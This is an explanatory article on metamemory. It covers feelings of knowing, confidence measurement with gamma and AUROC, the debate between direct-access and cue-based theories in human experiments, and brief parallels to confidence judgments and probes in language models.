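# Direct-access and cue-based theories of metamemory, in people and in language models

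## What are feelings of knowing and confidence judgments, and how is their accuracy measured?

Metamemory is the set of judgments people make about the contents and reliability of their own memory. Someone who can't recall a name but is confident they would recognise it makes such a judgment, as does a student who stops studying a chapter because they think they have learned it. Psychologists have studied these judgments in the laboratory since the 1960s. A central dispute is whether people detect the stored memory itself or infer from other signs that it must be there. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the same terms to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed that work in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition of the terms as applied to these models.

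In *Memory's Knowledge of Its Own Knowledge*, Koriat (1994) describes being unable to recall, at a conference on memory, the author of a book he had read many years earlier. He felt quite sure that the name contained a W and an N, was less sure about an S, and struggled with the letters for a whole day. In the evening a friend suggested "Wason", which was wrong, but Koriat saw at once that his letters had probably come from that name. He put them aside and after a while recalled the right name, McKellar, which contains none of the three. His strong feeling that he knew the name was correct, even though the letters that had come to mind were wrong.

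### The kinds of judgment

A feeling of knowing is a judgment that one knows, or would recognise, an answer one cannot currently produce. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) reserve the phrase "on the tip of the tongue" for when this feeling is so intense that the word seems about to surface. Both states normally follow a failed attempt at recall.

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, arranged other judgments by when people make them during learning and remembering. People make ease-of-learning judgments before they study, guessing how hard each item will be to learn. They make judgments of learning during or after study, predicting how well they will do on a later test of items they can recall now. They make retrospective confidence judgments after they answer, estimating how likely the answer is to be right.

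The timing of these judgments matters. Nelson and Narens report that ease-of-learning judgments, judgments of learning and feelings of knowing do not correlate highly with one another, so a finding about one kind may not hold for another. They also allow for a very fast feeling of knowing that precedes the memory search, like that of a quiz contestant who buzzes before having the answer. People make fairly accurate judgments of this sort in less time than they need to recall the answer.

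A single session can collect several kinds of judgment. In *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences Enhance Metacognitive Sensitivity of Confidence Evaluation*, participants tried to name famous faces or answer general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer, they reported any tip-of-the-tongue state or feeling of knowing, then chose between two answers and rated their confidence in the choice. Their confidence ratings distinguished correct from incorrect choices better after a tip-of-the-tongue state or a strong feeling of knowing.

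### Hart's procedure

How would anyone check a claim to know something that the claimant can't produce? Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, supplied the method that the field still uses. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, set out its three steps:

1. Recall. A person tries to answer general-information questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. The experimenter keeps the questions that the person fails.
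2. Judgment. For each failed question, the person predicts whether they would recognise the right answer.
3. Recognition. The person takes a multiple-choice test on the same questions. For the planet question the options were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

The last step, a recognition test, checks whether people know the answers they claimed to know. Recognition is generally more sensitive than recall, so it can separate unrecalled items that left some trace in memory from those that left none. If feelings of knowing are at all accurate, people should recognise more of the answers they claimed to know than of those they said they didn't.

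Hart ran the procedure twice, with 22 people and then with 16, and his participants could predict both their successes and their failures on the recognition test. He concluded that the feeling is "a relatively accurate indicator of memory storage". That goes a little beyond what he measured, since the feeling predicted test performance rather than storage itself. The samples were also very small, but the result has held up. Nelson and colleagues reviewed dozens of later experiments, including some with children and older adults and some that used nonsense syllables or the names of entertainers. They describe accuracy as reliably above chance but far from perfect.

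### Resolution and calibration

Accuracy can mean resolution, which is how well judgments separate known items from unknown ones, or calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual rates of being correct. Liu and colleagues draw the same distinction for people and models, but call resolution "sensitivity".

To see the difference, suppose a person fails six questions, then rates how likely they are to recognize the right answer to each, from 0 (certain they won't) to 100 (certain they will). They then take the recognition test. *Memory accessibility as a cue for perceived importance* used this rating scale with 99 undergraduates.

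| Question | Judgment | Recognition test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | right |
| B | 70 | right |
| C | 70 | wrong |
| D | 40 | right |
| E | 20 | wrong |
| F | 10 | wrong |

Measuring resolution starts with pairing every question the person got right with every question they got wrong. Three of each makes nine pairs. In seven of them, the correctly answered question had the higher judgment (A over C, E and F; B over E and F; D over E and F). In one pair, D and C, the incorrectly answered question, C, had the higher judgment. B and C tie.

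The Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation throws out ties and compares the other two counts:

gamma = (7 − 1) / (7 + 1) = 0.75

It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for judgments that are no help. AUROC, the measure that machine-learning researchers tend to use, keeps the ties and gives half credit for them:

AUROC = (7 + 0.5) / 9 ≈ 0.83

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the proportion of right items called known against the proportion of wrong items called known, as the threshold for saying "I know" is relaxed. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen right item received a higher judgment than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties counting half), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without ties, gamma equals twice the AUROC minus one, so the two measures carry the same information.

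Calibration compares the level of the judgments with the proportion of correct answers. The six judgments average 50, and the person got half the questions right, so overall the two match exactly. (A proper check would test whether items rated 70 are right 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other ratings, which takes far more than six items.) Suppose a second person has the same test results but rates A to F 99, 97, 97, 94, 92 and 91. The order hasn't changed, so gamma and AUROC stay the same, but the average judgment is now 95 for a success rate of 50 per cent, which is gross overconfidence. A third person with the same results who rates every question 50 is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 and gamma is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

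People's confidence can be badly calibrated. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students were told to keep studying each item until they were certain they would recall it. The students later recalled 49 per cent of the items.

Most research on metamemory has nevertheless measured resolution, and has done so with gamma. *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (2008) traces this practice largely to Nelson's *A comparison of current measures of the accuracy of feeling-of-knowing predictions* (1984), which compared eight measures and favored gamma. According to Vuorre and Metcalfe, Nelson favored it partly because it is in theory independent of how well people do on the memory task. Guessing casts doubt on that claim. If the person in the six-question example guesses F correctly and nothing else changes, the eight pairs split into four in the right order, three in the wrong order and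 one tie. Gamma then drops from 0.75 to 0.14, even though the person's insight into their own memory hasn't got worse.

A typical result comes from the first experiment by Nelson and colleagues, in which 32 students answered questions until each had failed 21. The students then saw these questions three at a time and chose the ones whose answers they thought they were most likely to recognise. This produced a ranking, so the experiment could measure resolution but not calibration. On a four-choice test, the students scored 49 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing. Gamma averaged .29, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .15 to .43. Ignoring ties, that is an AUROC of about 0.65. Besides lucky guesses, Nelson and colleagues identify the wrong options as a source of noise, because some are easier to confuse with the answer than others and a person can sometimes reach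 the right option by ruling out the rest. They therefore tried a test without wrong options, flashing the correct answer for longer and longer exposures until the student could identify it. Items with a stronger feeling of knowing needed slightly fewer flashes (gamma −.16).

Although these numbers are modest, people rely heavily on such judgments. Koriat's *Metamemory* describes an experiment in which students stood to win one shekel for each right answer they volunteered and lose one for each wrong answer. For recall questions, the gamma between a student's confidence in an answer and the decision to volunteer it was .97. Students also relied very heavily on their confidence when it was a poor guide to whether they were right, and they would have lost a great deal of money on those questions if the experimenters had collected it.

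### Two explanations of the same accuracy

According to the direct-access hypothesis, a feeling of knowing comes from detecting the stored memory itself, independently of anything retrieval brings up. According to the cue-based hypothesis, people infer that they know from signs that usually accompany knowing, such as a familiar question or fragments of an answer.

People can accurately judge whether they will recognise an answer they can't recall. Psychologists long took this accuracy as evidence for direct access, but inference can also produce it. Koriat remarks that he would give himself no chance of recognising who won the 1970 Pulitzer Prize for photography, because he knows nothing about photography. He is very likely correct, and he didn't have to search his memory for the winner's name. If a test mixed ten such questions with ten on a subject he knows well, judgments based only on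 topic would produce a high gamma, as would judgments based on detecting stored answers.

Judgments could be more accurate than chance without using any information about the individual, because some questions are easier than others. A person who sensed which questions most people can answer would often be right about which ones they could answer themselves. To examine this possibility, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) compared each person's feeling of knowing with predictions based on the percentage of other people who had recalled the answer.

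Imperfect accuracy doesn't rule out direct access either. A flawless detector that could output only "stored" or "not stored" would still have an AUROC below 1 on a multiple-choice test, because lucky guesses and wrong answers would get the same low judgment, and those ties count for only half in AUROC. Gamma excludes ties, so it would stay at 1, but it would usually drop too if people had to rank the questions, as the students in Nelson and colleagues' study did, because the order among answers they had never stored would be arbitrary. Koriat (1993) therefore treats the accuracy of feelings of knowing and their basis as separate questions. Identifying the basis requires an experiment that changes the cues without changing the stored answer, or the reverse. Koriat's search for the name McKellar doesn't separate the two, because he had both an answer in memory that a detector could find and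 a few letters (Wason's letters) from which he could infer that he knew it.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this using weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large model has billions of weights, and they usually stay fixed while the model is answering questions. The intermediate results are numbers called activations, which the model computes anew for each text.

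The model processes text through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has a hidden state, a vector of typically thousands of activations, which the layer revises using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for each possible next token. It turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. To simplify, suppose the text asks for the capital of Australia and the vocabulary has only three tokens, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with scores of 3, 2 and 1. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

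Researchers can compute a language model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, or they can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. They can also ask the model whether it can answer a question before it tries, which is closer to what Hart asked people. For models, "feeling of knowing" means this judgment made before answering and implies nothing about experience. As with people, researchers score both kinds of judgment by marking the answers right or wrong and computing AUROC and calibration.

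Researchers can also examine a model's intermediate steps, which Hart could not do with his participants. One way is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's hidden states. To train a probe for correctness, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions, saves the hidden state at the last token of each question, and records whether the model then answered correctly. The probe learns a coefficient for each number in the hidden state. It multiplies each number by its coefficient, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the model will answer correctly. The probe's AUROC on new questions shows how much information about correctness a simple classifier can recover from the hidden state.

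A probe may score well because it detects the topic, as Koriat did with the photography prize. A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the information in its hidden state, because the researcher trained the probe to find it.

Interventions address the second problem. The researcher changes an activation, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the output with what the model produces without the change. The change might add a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state, remove the hidden state's component along that direction, or substitute activations from a different question. If this shifts the model's claim to know the answer, and a random change of the same size does not, then the activation helps cause the claim. However, a large enough change will put the network into states that no real text produces, and the output may change only because the computation was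 disrupted. The most informative result is an intervention that changes the model's judgment that it can answer without affecting the quality of its answers, or that makes the answers worse without changing the judgment.

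## Why did psychologists think that people read their memories directly?

Hart explained the accuracy of feelings of knowing by proposing that memory includes a monitor that detects whether an answer is stored without retrieving it. A person who is asked a question consults the monitor first and starts searching only if it registers the answer. If the search fails, the person still knows that the answer is stored.

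Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, rejects Hart's theory but defends it against the objection that it only moves the problem, since it must now explain how the monitor detects what is in memory. A computer disk has a directory of file names, so the computer can look for a name without opening any files. Memory could in principle have something similar.

Hart argued that a monitor would be useful because memory is unreliable. A person who knows that an answer isn't stored can stop searching and look it up, and one who knows that it is stored needn't learn it again. People do seem to skip some searches altogether. In *Our knowledge of our own knowledge*, Koriat (1995) gives the example of being asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents. Anyone can reply "I have no idea" at once. Koriat's *Metamemory* sets out another argument, that people must have some way of recognising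 the right name when they retrieve it, or they would never stop searching. Perhaps the same mechanism can detect the name before they retrieve it.

The usefulness of a monitor doesn't show that one exists, and the data on search times only partly support the argument. In two experiments by Nelson and colleagues, students spent slightly longer on failed questions when they had a stronger feeling of knowing (gamma .17 and .12). But search time wasn't reliably related to whether they could recognise the answer (.10 and .02). The students also judged their feeling of knowing after searching, so a long search may have produced the feeling rather than the other way round.

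### Accuracy and partial recall

The main evidence for the monitor was that people's predictions in Hart's experiments were more accurate than chance. The theory also fits the experience of having a word on the tip of the tongue. Koriat writes that he sometimes feels he is directly detecting the word.

Some evidence came from patients with brain damage. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, have worse memories and less accurate feelings of knowing, and other research links inaccurate feelings of knowing to frontal-lobe damage. If brain damage can impair monitoring alone, monitoring may be a separate mechanism. However, damage to a process of inference could have the same effect.

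People in tip-of-the-tongue states seemed to have access to the missing word itself. Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "tip of the tongue" phenomenon*, read people definitions of rare English words and asked them for the words, which produced several hundred of these states. Before the word came to them, people knew some of its letters, how many syllables it had and where the main stress fell. The closer they were to recalling the word, the more accurate this information was. A definition doesn't reveal how many syllables a word has, so people must have been retrieving some of what they had stored about the word.

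But recalling some of a word's letters is partial retrieval, and a monitor is supposed to detect the word without retrieving any of it. People might feel that they know a word because a monitor has detected it, or because two of its letters have come to mind. Koriat later based his theory on the second possibility.

A 1982 experiment that Nelson and colleagues cite came closer to testing the role of the memory trace, the lasting change that stores a fact. It varied how thoroughly people had learned items that they later failed to recall. More learning produced stronger feelings of knowing. These feelings predicted recognition when people had studied the items until they got them right four times (gamma .40), but not when they had stopped after getting them right once (.00). The results are consistent with a monitor that responds to stronger traces, but extra learning also makes the question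 more familiar and leaves memories of having studied it. Nelson and colleagues cite the result in support of inference.

### Nelson, Gerler and Narens's classification and tests

Nelson and colleagues listed twelve possible bases for a feeling of knowing. In the six that they called trace-access mechanisms, the person has some access to the unrecalled item. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia might be responding to:

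- the strength of the link between the question and "Canberra"
- the strength of that link in one direction only, when recognition also depends on the link from the answer back to the question
- images or facts about Canberra, without its name
- part of the name
- the wrong city, such as Sydney
- some of the many attributes that make up the memory.

In the other six, which they called inferential, the person relies on different information. The person might remember a geography class in which everyone learned the capitals, or merely believe that they took one. The question might be familiar. They might consider themselves good at geography, think that most people know the answer, or not want to look stupid.

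The trace-access group is much broader than Hart's theory. It includes the case where someone asked for the capital of Australia feels they know the answer because Sydney has come to mind, even though they haven't detected Canberra. It also includes partial recall of a name, which later cue-based theories treat as a cue.

Hart's later version, from 1967, is a link-strength theory with two thresholds. If the link is stronger than the higher threshold, the person recalls the answer. If its strength falls between the two, they can't recall the answer but feel that they know it. If it is below the lower threshold, they feel that they don't know it. Hart thought some traces might be too weak for the monitor to detect but still make the answer easier to relearn.

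Nelson and colleagues tested whether feelings of knowing predict relearning. Each student saw 12 questions they had failed, each for five seconds, followed by the answer for one second. After each answer they counted backwards by threes for 30 seconds, to stop them rehearsing it. They then tried to recall all 12 answers and got 66 per cent right. Gamma between their earlier feelings of knowing and relearning was .34, compared with .28 for recognition in a separate group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is consistent with Hart's model, because traces above his lower threshold are stronger than those below it and should be easier to relearn. It would count against the model if people could predict relearning among items that all fell below the threshold, but the experiment didn't isolate those. Nelson and colleagues also point out that nobody can measure the strength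 of a link directly, which makes any theory of this kind hard to test.

In their test with flashed answers, the screen showed only keyboard symbols, never the answer, for three questions per student. Students gave the right answer 38 per cent of the time for the question with their strongest feeling of knowing, and 3 per cent of the time for the one with their weakest. They were right much more often on questions they had earlier answered wrongly than on those they had left blank (29 against 5 per cent). One explanation is that two answers had originally come to mind and they had given the wrong one. If so, some of the accuracy of feelings of knowing comes from answers that people have already retrieved and rejected, and a monitor isn't needed to explain it.

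Even excluding the items they identified on the first flash, students needed about four exposures to identify 40 per cent of the answers with the strongest feeling of knowing, and about six for those with the weakest. Inference could explain this difference too, since someone who knows a lot about a subject will probably find its names easier to make out.

### Confidence as a reading of memory strength

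Later theories kept the idea of strength but dropped the separate monitor. In signal detection theory, a word on a recognition test evokes a memory strength, and the person says they have seen the word before if that strength exceeds a threshold. Their confidence depends on how the same strength compares with other thresholds. With the main threshold at 0, a strength of 0.2 might produce a hesitant yes and a strength of 2 a confident one. Confidence is direct in the sense that it is based on the same quantity as the decision.

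Jang, Wallsten and Huber (2012), in *A Stochastic Detection and Retrieval Model for the Study of Metacognition*, relaxed this assumption, partly because earlier studies had found that confidence and recall can come apart. Their model takes two samples of memory strength for each item. Recall depends on *x* and confidence on *y*. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. A person recalls the item if *x* exceeds a threshold that varies randomly around C_M with standard deviation σ_M. Their confidence rating depends on where *y* falls among several thresholds C₁, C₂ and so on, which vary with standard deviation σ_C. In the simpler version, where the confidence thresholds move up and down together, the probability of recalling an item and giving it the intermediate rating *i* is

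P(rating *i*, recalled) = ∬ h(x, y; ρ) · Φ((x − C_M)/σ_M) · [Φ((y − C_i)/σ_C) − Φ((y − C_{i+1})/σ_C)] dx dy

Here h is the joint density of the two strengths and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first Φ term is the probability that *x* is strong enough for recall, and the bracketed term is the probability that *y* falls between the two neighbouring thresholds.

It follows that the overall correlation between what drives recall and what drives confidence is

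r = ρ / √((1 + σ_M²)(1 + σ_C²))

Confidence can therefore be a poor guide to recall because it draws on different information than recall does (low ρ), because the confidence thresholds are unstable (high σ_C), or because the recall threshold is unstable (high σ_M). Gamma alone can't distinguish these causes.

The model doesn't specify what *y* consists of. A high ρ would be consistent with a judgment read directly from the trace or with one based on cues that closely track it. Jang and colleagues present the model as a way to measure these influences, and it can't by itself distinguish direct access from inference.

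### Judgments made after a delay

Delayed judgments of learning are among the most accurate metamemory judgments. People study pairs of words, then see the first word of each pair and predict whether they will recall the second. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, one group of 45 people made some of these predictions right after studying each pair and others after studying the whole list. Gamma was .32 for the immediate judgments and .93 for the delayed ones. *Enhanced memory at delays* (Kelemen and Weaver, 1997) describes judgments made after five minutes as "almost perfectly accurate".

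Nelson and Dunlosky, who discovered the effect in 1991, thought that a delay gives people better access to the information they will need on the test. Right after study, the second word is still in short-term memory, which makes every pair seem well learned. Later, the word is no longer in short-term memory, so the judgment reflects long-term memory. In a follow-up paper, Dunlosky and Nelson (1994) noted that immediate judgments did not reflect how forming mental images and spacing out repetitions improve later recall.

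Spellman and Bjork proposed in 1992 that the judgment changes the memory. On their account, people asked for a prediction silently try to recall the word. If they succeed after a delay, they predict confidently that they will remember it, and the practice makes them more likely to do so on the final test. *Delaying judgments of learning affects memory, not metamemory* (Kimball and Metcalfe, 2003) supports this account. If the account is right, delayed judgments should improve recall, but Sikström and Jönsson (2005) reviewed the relevant studies and found no consistent improvement.

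Jang and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by fitting their model three times, each time letting only one of σ_M, σ_C and ρ differ between immediate and delayed judgments. Only the version in which σ_C could differ fitted about as well as one in which all three could. In that version, the estimate of σ_C fell from 2.27 for immediate judgments to 0.05 for delayed ones, which supports Nelson and Dunlosky's account. But the test depends on translating verbal theories into parameters, and Jang and colleagues accept that supporters of Spellman and Bjork might dispute the translation.

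The parameters should also be interpreted with care, because the model can describe the same inaccurate judgments as a noisy reading of the right information or a clean reading of the wrong information. In another comparison, of judgments before and after a recall test, the best-fitting version changed ρ instead. The experiment had two groups in the same condition, making immediate judgments with no earlier test. One analysis described this condition as ρ = .91 with much noise in the confidence thresholds, and the other as ρ = .35 with almost none. The formula for r gives similar values for the two sets of estimates, about .33 and .35.

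Neither side proposes that people can detect a memory without retrieving it, which is the more important point for direct access. In Nelson and Dunlosky's theory, too, people assess information they have retrieved from short-term and long-term memory. The simplest strategy would be to try to recall the word and give a high rating if it comes. This would explain why people use the ends of the rating scale so much after a delay. In the delayed condition, people rated about 40 per cent of the pairs zero and then failed to recall them.

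### Three meanings of direct access

"Direct access" can therefore refer to three different claims:

- **Detection without retrieval.** A mechanism registers that an answer is stored, whatever does or doesn't come to mind. This is Hart's monitor.
- **Reading strength during retrieval.** The attempt to remember produces a signal of strength, and the judgment uses it. This is the assumption in signal detection theory.
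- **Causation by the trace.** The stored answer helps to cause the judgment by some route, perhaps a long one.

Cue-based theorists can accept causation by the trace. If someone recalls that a name starts with M and concludes that they know it, the stored name caused the judgment by supplying the letter. Reading strength during retrieval is close to a cue-based account as well, particularly if "strength" just means how easily something comes to mind. The real conflict is over detection without retrieval, and none of the evidence so far requires it. The two theories do make different predictions about it:

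| Situation | Detection without retrieval | Cue-based inference |
|---|---|---|
| The question becomes more familiar, but storage of the answer doesn't change | Judgments stay the same | Judgments rise |
| Wrong fragments come to mind | Judgments stay the same | Judgments rise |
| The stored answer gets stronger, but the available cues don't change | Judgments rise | Judgments stay the same |
| Questions bring mostly wrong answers to mind | Judgments still predict recognition | Judgments may predict nothing, or the reverse of the truth |

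The predictions about wrong answers follow from Hart's view that monitoring is separate from retrieval. Koriat points out that a wrong name might block the right one from coming to mind, but it shouldn't interfere with a monitor that detects the right one. Koriat and Ma'ayan (2005) likewise say the central implication of direct access is that these judgments are inherently accurate. A monitor might make random errors, but it shouldn't be systematically wrong about a whole class of questions.

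Strengthening the memory of an answer without changing the cues is much harder, because a stronger memory usually brings more of the answer to mind. Speed is also an imperfect test. A judgment that people can make before retrieving anything can't depend on fragments of the answer, but it could still depend on how familiar the question is.

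## How do familiarity and fluency mislead people about what they know?

To find out whether a feeling of knowing depends on the question or on the stored answer, an experimenter can change one and leave the other alone. Suppose the question is "Which composer wrote the opera *Norma*?" If people rate the words "opera" and "Norma" for pleasantness beforehand, the question will seem more familiar, but they will be no closer to knowing the answer, Bellini. If they read "Bellini" in a list instead, the answer should be easier to recall, but the question will be no more familiar. A monitor like Hart's should produce a stronger feeling of knowing only after people read "Bellini", whereas an inference from familiarity should do so only after they rate the question's words.

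Both halves of the experiment need a memory test as a check. If rating the words in the question also helps people recall Bellini, a stronger feeling of knowing could simply reflect better memory. If reading "Bellini" doesn't help people recall it, the memory wasn't strengthened, so an unchanged judgment means nothing. The first half can provide stronger evidence because its key result is a rise in judgments without better memory. The second half depends on finding no change in judgments when memory improves, and a small experiment can easily miss a small change.

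### Familiar words, unknown answers

The psychologist Lynne Reder proposed the cue-familiarity hypothesis in *Strategy Selection in Question Answering* (1987). According to this hypothesis, a question automatically produces a quick feeling of knowing that depends on how familiar its words are, and people use that feeling to decide whether to search their memory or try something else, such as working out the answer.

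Koriat and Levy-Sadot summarise her test of it. Participants judged the frequency of various words, some of which later appeared in general-knowledge questions. This exposure strengthened their initial feeling that they knew the answers, without a matching improvement in recall or recognition. Other researchers found the same kind of error when they made questions with unknown answers more familiar. People took longer to say they didn't know, and more often wrongly claimed that they did.

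People make Reder's judgment before they search memory, whereas they make Hart's after a search has failed. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, concede that using Hart's term for Reder's judgment may have caused confusion. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, report that people in Reder's experiments who simply answered a question took as long as those who made the judgment and then answered. People may therefore make the judgment even when they aren't asked to, although these times don't show what they base it on.

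### Practised arithmetic problems

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, used arithmetic problems like 25 × 39. Hardly anyone has memorised the answers to such problems, so the experimenters could control how often each person met each number, problem and answer. People had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it. If they chose to retrieve, they had 1.4 seconds to start answering, and if they chose to calculate, they had 20 seconds. A correct retrieval earned far more than a correct calculation, which gave people a reason to choose retrieval only when they expected it to work.

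In Reder and Ritter's study, people's knowledge of the answers to arithmetic problems and their feeling of knowing rose together with practice, as direct access predicts. But when Reder and Ritter varied exposure to whole problems and to their parts separately, exposure to the parts predicted the feeling of knowing better than knowledge of the answer did. They also changed the operator in some problems, so a person who had practised 25 + 39 might see 25 × 39. People were as likely to think they knew the answers to these altered problems as to the originals, though they had never learned those answers.

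A monitor that detects stored answers shouldn't make this mistake, but people might have made it without relying on familiarity. Someone who misread 25 × 39 as the practised sum, 25 + 39, could have started to retrieve 64 and taken that as a sign of knowing the answer. The judgment would then depend on a partly retrieved answer, though the wrong one.

Schunn and colleagues tested this possibility with problems that people saw often but rarely answered. Half the problems used multiplication and half used an invented operation called "sharp". To work out 52 # 34, people added the tens digits (8) and the units digits (6), multiplied the two sums together and then by three, and gave the last two digits of the result, 44. On five of every seven presentations, on average, the screen went blank as soon as the person had chosen to retrieve the answer or calculate it, so the problem became more familiar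 but the person got no practice at the answer. If the choice depended on glimpsing an answer, these presentations shouldn't have made people choose retrieval more often.

Among the rarely answered problems, people were more likely to choose retrieval for those they had seen more often. A logistic regression on data from 20 people gave a coefficient of 0.128 for each time a person had seen the problem. Each extra viewing therefore multiplied the odds of choosing retrieval by e^0.128, or about 1.14, and ten extra viewings would multiply them by about 3.6. The coefficient for each time a person had answered the problem was −0.281, so answering apparently made them less likely to choose retrieval, which neither hypothesis predicts. The two counts rise together, so their effects are hard to separate and the sizes of both coefficients are somewhat uncertain.

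Schunn and colleagues also found that, after they controlled for the total time a person had spent on a problem, it made no detectable difference whether the problem was one of the rarely answered ones. However, this total included time spent looking at the correct answer, so it wasn't a pure measure of familiarity with the question. Extra viewings also didn't make people answer faster, which might have happened if each viewing had involved some retrieval.

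People's choices were nevertheless good overall. Gamma was .82 for multiplication and .87 for sharp, far higher than in most studies of judgments made after failed recall. In most of the experiment, as in ordinary life, people who had seen a problem many times had also seen its answer many times, so familiarity was a good guide. It misleads people when an experimenter breaks that link.

### A model of the mistake

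Schunn and colleagues explain these results with a model called SAC, short for "source of activation confusion". In this model memory is a network of nodes. The nodes for 25, 39 and the plus sign connect to a node for the whole problem, 25 + 39, which connects in turn to a node for 64. Each node has a long-term strength B, which depends on how often and how recently the person has met it:

B = c Σ tᵢ^(−d)

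Here tᵢ is the time since the *i*th encounter, and c and d are constants. If d were 0.5, a problem seen once, 100 seconds ago, would have a strength of 0.1c. Another encounter 25 seconds ago would add 0.2c, for a total of 0.3c.

Seeing a problem also gives its node a temporary boost, so that its current activation A is higher than B. After each trial, A loses a fixed proportion p of the difference:

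ΔA = −p(A − B)

Schunn and colleagues set p at 0.8. If a node has a long-term strength of 20 and an activation of 60, its activation falls to 28 after one trial and to about 20.3 after three.

In the model, people decide whether to retrieve an answer by how active the problem node is. The numbers in 25 × 39 send activation to the node for 25 + 39, which produces a feeling of knowing even though the operator is different. The model also explains why people would make this judgment when they could simply try to retrieve the answer. Activation must reach the problem node before the answer, so a person can check the problem node first.

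In a second experiment, familiarity with a problem still affected people's choices 24 hours after they had gained it. The temporary boost would have vanished long before then, so the effect must depend on something that lasts. In the model, people therefore do read the strength of something in memory, but it is the stored problem rather than the stored answer.

Paynter and colleagues looked for this early judgment in the brain by repeating the arithmetic task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. In the 19 people whose recordings they could compare, trials with a correct retrieval produced a more positive signal at the front of the head than trials on which people chose to calculate. The difference occurred between 180 and 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared. Nine other people never retrieved a correct answer in time, and their recordings didn't show this difference.

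Paynter and colleagues suggest that the signal reflects how easily people process a familiar problem. The timing makes it unlikely that people had already recalled the answer, but an early detector of stored answers could produce the same result, because people knew the answer on one set of trials and usually didn't on the other. Problems with a changed operator would have been more informative, since they are familiar but have no stored answer, but the experiment included only 16 of them, too few to analyse.

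### Changing the question and the answer separately

Reder's experiments concern judgments made before a search. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested judgments made after recall has failed, and varied both the cue and the answer in the same experiments. People first rated some words for pleasantness. They then studied word pairs, half of which began with a word they had rated. They read the second word of some pairs and generated the second word of others. Generating a word usually makes it easier to remember. Later they saw the first word of each pair and tried to recall the second.

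Generating the second word improved recall but did not affect feelings of knowing, while rating the first word strengthened feelings of knowing but did not affect recall. Together, these results make it hard to argue that the judgments depend only on how retrievable the answer is.

The results were less clear with general-knowledge questions. In a third experiment, people tried to recall the answer, then saw either words from the question or the answer itself. Both kinds of exposure strengthened their feelings of knowing. Schunn and colleagues call the overall pattern equivocal and note that exposure to the cue sometimes made recall less accurate. Koriat and Levy-Sadot conclude that exposure to the answer "generally failed" to affect the judgments. That conclusion fits the experiments with word pairs but doesn't explain the third experiment.

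Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993), in *The Cue-Familiarity Heuristic in Metacognition*, used interference between two lists to separate the familiarity of a cue from memory for its answer. Suppose the first list includes the pair "river–candle" and the second includes "river–hammer". The word "river" is more familiar than a cue that appears only in the second list, but having learned "candle" doesn't help people recall "hammer" and may make it harder. After failing to recall a word from the second list, people had stronger feelings of knowing if its cue had also appeared in the first. Repeating the answer words across the lists didn't have this effect.

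The design also allowed a comparison with repeated pairs. After studying "river–candle" twice, people remember "candle" much better than they remember "hammer" after studying "river–candle" and then "river–hammer", although they see "river" twice in both cases. Feelings of knowing did not follow how memorable the answers were in any of the four experiments.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot object that familiarity may not have caused all these effects by itself. A familiar question usually brings more to mind. In one of Metcalfe and colleagues' experiments, exposure to the cue led people to give more answers, both right and wrong. In another study, people were more confident that they would recognise the capital of a US state if they had recently seen the names of other cities there. Those names might have made the state seem more familiar, or they might have come to mind as possible answers.

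Another objection is that if exposure to the right answer has no effect, the judgment doesn't depend on partial recall of that answer, but it could still depend on the total amount of information that comes to mind, right or wrong. In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's own model, familiarity acts first and partial information later. Whether people rely on familiarity or on partial information, they would be inferring that they know.

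### Fluent answers

People may infer familiarity from fluency, the ease with which they process something. Bernstein (2005) describes an experiment in which people processed a word faster if they had already been shown it as a prime. This ease made the word feel familiar, and people attributed the familiarity to either the prime or earlier training, depending on whether they were aware of the prime. So people can notice that a word is easy to process and still be wrong about why.

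Kelley and Lindsay (1993), in *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing*, applied this idea to confidence in answers. Before a general-knowledge test, people read a list that contained correct answers to some questions and plausible wrong answers to others. For example, one question asked for Buffalo Bill's surname, for which the correct answer was Cody and a related wrong answer was Hickok. Reading an answer beforehand made people give it more often, faster and with more confidence. Koriat notes in *Metamemory* that confidence rose whether the answer was right or wrong.

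If people checked each answer against stored knowledge, they shouldn't become more confident in "Hickok" because they have just read the name. They would make this error if they inferred confidence from speed, because people who know an answer well usually produce it quickly.

In *The Mismeasure of Memory*, Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) asked people easy general-knowledge questions and had them predict, after each answer, whether they would be able to recall it later without seeing the question again. People were more confident they would recall the answers that had come to mind quickly. But they later recalled more of the answers that had come slowly, probably because a longer search left them with a better memory of having given the answer.

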